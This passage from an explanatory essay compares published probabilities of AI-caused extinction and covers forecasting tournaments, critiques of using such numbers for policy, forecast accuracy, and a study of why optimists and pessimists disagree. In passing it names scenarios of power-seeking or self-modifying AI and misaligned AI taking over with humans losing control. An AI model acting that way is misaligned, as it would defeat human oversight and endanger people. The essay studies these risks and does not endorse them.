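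In April and May 2023 the institute brought together 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk and 11 who were concerned. They spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and talking. This time they estimated the probability that by 2100 humanity would go extinct or suffer a collapse from which it would not recover. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Several of those who changed their estimates said the arguments they had heard were not the reason.

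### Which outcome is each number about?

Many comparisons of these estimates are misleading because the questions differ in what they count and when it has to happen.

| Estimate | Extinction? | Disempowerment without mass death? | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, 2021 | Yes, if it follows from AI seeking power | Yes | 2070 | 5%, later over 10% |
| Superforecasters on Carlsmith's argument, 2023 | Yes, on the same condition | Yes | 2070 | 1% |
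| Grace and colleagues' survey, 2023 | Yes | Yes | None, or 100 years | 5% to 10% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Yes | No | 2100 | 0.38% |
| Tournament AI experts, 2022 | Yes | No | 2100 | 3% |
| Sceptics and concerned group, 2023 | Yes | Not unless society also collapses | 2100 | 0.12% and 20% |

The concerned group's 20% is therefore much more alarming than the survey's 5%, because it covers fewer outcomes and has an earlier deadline than two of the survey's three questions. Other estimates assume part of the disaster has already happened. For example, Greenblatt's 25% chance of extinction applies only if misaligned AI has taken over. If the chance of such a takeover were 10%, the overall chance of extinction from it would be 2.5%.

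The wording of a question can greatly change people's estimates. In a tournament-related survey of the public, the median estimate of existential risk was 5% when the question was asked one way and 1 in 15 million when it was asked another way.

### Are the numbers good enough for policy?

In July 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published an essay called *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They describe three ways to justify a probability. The first is to count similar past cases, as insurers do, but there are none for human extinction caused by AI. The second is to calculate it from a theory, as astronomers do when they use the laws of physics to work out the chance of an asteroid impact, but no comparable theory exists for AI. The third is personal judgement, and they see little reason for governments to restrict people's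 activities because of a forecaster's intuition.

They think a good record on other questions does not solve the problem, because skill at forecasting rare events is very hard to test. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 unlikely events a 1% chance, when the true chance is 1 in 10,000. There is a 99% probability that none of the events will happen. The forecaster's record will then look excellent, even though every estimate was a hundred times too high.

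Narayanan and Kapoor still favour precautions that would make sense across a wide range of risk estimates, such as strengthening society's defences against threats that AI might make worse.

Carlsmith observes that people's actions often amount to bets on the future, whether or not they write down a forecast. A government that does nothing about AI is acting as if the risk were small enough to ignore. Carlsmith also thinks a rough number is better than a phrase such as "significant risk", because it lets others see exactly where they disagree. In 1951, for example, American intelligence analysts agreed to write that there was a "serious possibility" of an attack on Yugoslavia. When one of them, Sherman Kent, asked his colleagues what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

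Another answer is that some decisions would be the same at any of the published estimates. Suppose a safety measure costs $10 billion and would reduce the risk of extinction by one hundredth of its current size. If each of the 8.2 billion people alive is valued at $1 million, the measure is worth its cost whenever the risk is above about 0.012%. The superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI experts' 3% are both well above that. Despite their disagreement, both groups gave AI the largest share when asked in the tournament's surveys how to divide an extra $10,000 among existential risks.

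But the figure of one hundredth in this calculation is as much a guess as the probability of extinction, which helps Narayanan and Kapoor's case. With so many lives at stake, the same arithmetic could also justify almost any measure against almost any imaginable threat, including measures that made things worse. The estimates are useful for showing where people disagree and for choosing cheap precautions, but much less so for making a decision that would be right at 3% and wrong at 0.3%, such as an expensive ban.

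### How accurate have AI forecasts been?

Forecasts of AI progress are easier to check than forecasts of extinction. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI progress forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public were the least accurate. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress, while the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

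For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the two companies reached $100 billion in July. Even Todd, who was more bullish than most, had predicted a score of only 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026. Models reached 94% by September.

The tournament's own forecasters made similar mistakes. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of performing at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. The institute reviewed the early results that year and found no clear link between forecasters' accuracy and how much they worried about extinction.

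Researchers can use these records to check people's views of what AI can do and how widely people use it, but the records do not show whether AI will harm anyone. They are still indirectly relevant to the extinction forecasts, because a forecaster who expects powerful AI to arrive late usually gives a lower risk for 2100. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence, defined as AI that could cheaply replace human workers, would arrive by 2070. Under that assumption, the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%.

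Correcting the superforecasters' view of AI progress might multiply their estimate by about four, but their estimate would still be well below the experts'. Most of the disagreement must come from what both groups expect powerful AI to do, or how they expect people to respond. Someone who was wrong about the speed of progress could still be right about how hard it is to kill everyone. Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee also disagree about when AI systems could manage without people, but much of their disagreement is about robots' hands and repairs, and little of it is about test scores.

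### Where people disagree

In *Why They Disagree*, Özgecan Koçak, Phanish Puranam and Nghi Truong looked for the sources of disagreement in the arguments themselves. They used several language models to analyse interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, whose guests include many AI researchers and executives. The models identified each conclusion about AI risk and the premises behind it, and compared every optimistic argument about existential risk with every pessimistic one by a different speaker. The conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of the 9,182 pairs.

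The researchers then traced each contradiction to its root disagreements, the ones that would remain even if the speakers settled all the others. If people disagreed equally about every type of premise, the two columns below would match.

| Type of premise | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causes (what leads to what) | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
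| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definitions | About 5% | About 4% |

People on both sides mostly accept the same facts about today's AI and want the same outcome, but they disagree about what will happen next and why. The most common pessimistic argument was that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals that left no place for people. The optimists mostly replied that there was no credible path to superintelligence in the near future, or that because people design AI, it lacks the drives that would make it dangerous. The second reply rejects the Use premise, and neither has much to do with how many people would survive a famine or a blackout.

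Podcast guests are not a representative sample, and the method covers only what people said in public. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the arguments the language models extracted and had no reservations about 196 of them. The superforecasters' answers to Carlsmith's argument give some independent support, because they disagreed with him most about whether AI systems would do great damage and whether people would then lose control, which are also questions of cause and effect. The exception is his last premise, that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, which is largely a question of values. The superforecasters put it at 40% and he put it at 95%.

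*Why They Disagree* compares, among others, two computer scientists, the optimist Yann LeCun and the pessimist Roman Yampolskiy. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and thinks that many good AI systems could contain a bad one. Yampolskiy expects AI systems to modify themselves, and thinks they cannot be kept safe forever because no complex software has ever stayed free of bugs. In the threshold argument's terms, they disagree mainly about No rescue. LeCun points out that people have always found countermeasures to new technologies, while Yampolskiy thinks this record is a poor guide because people could recover from earlier failures.
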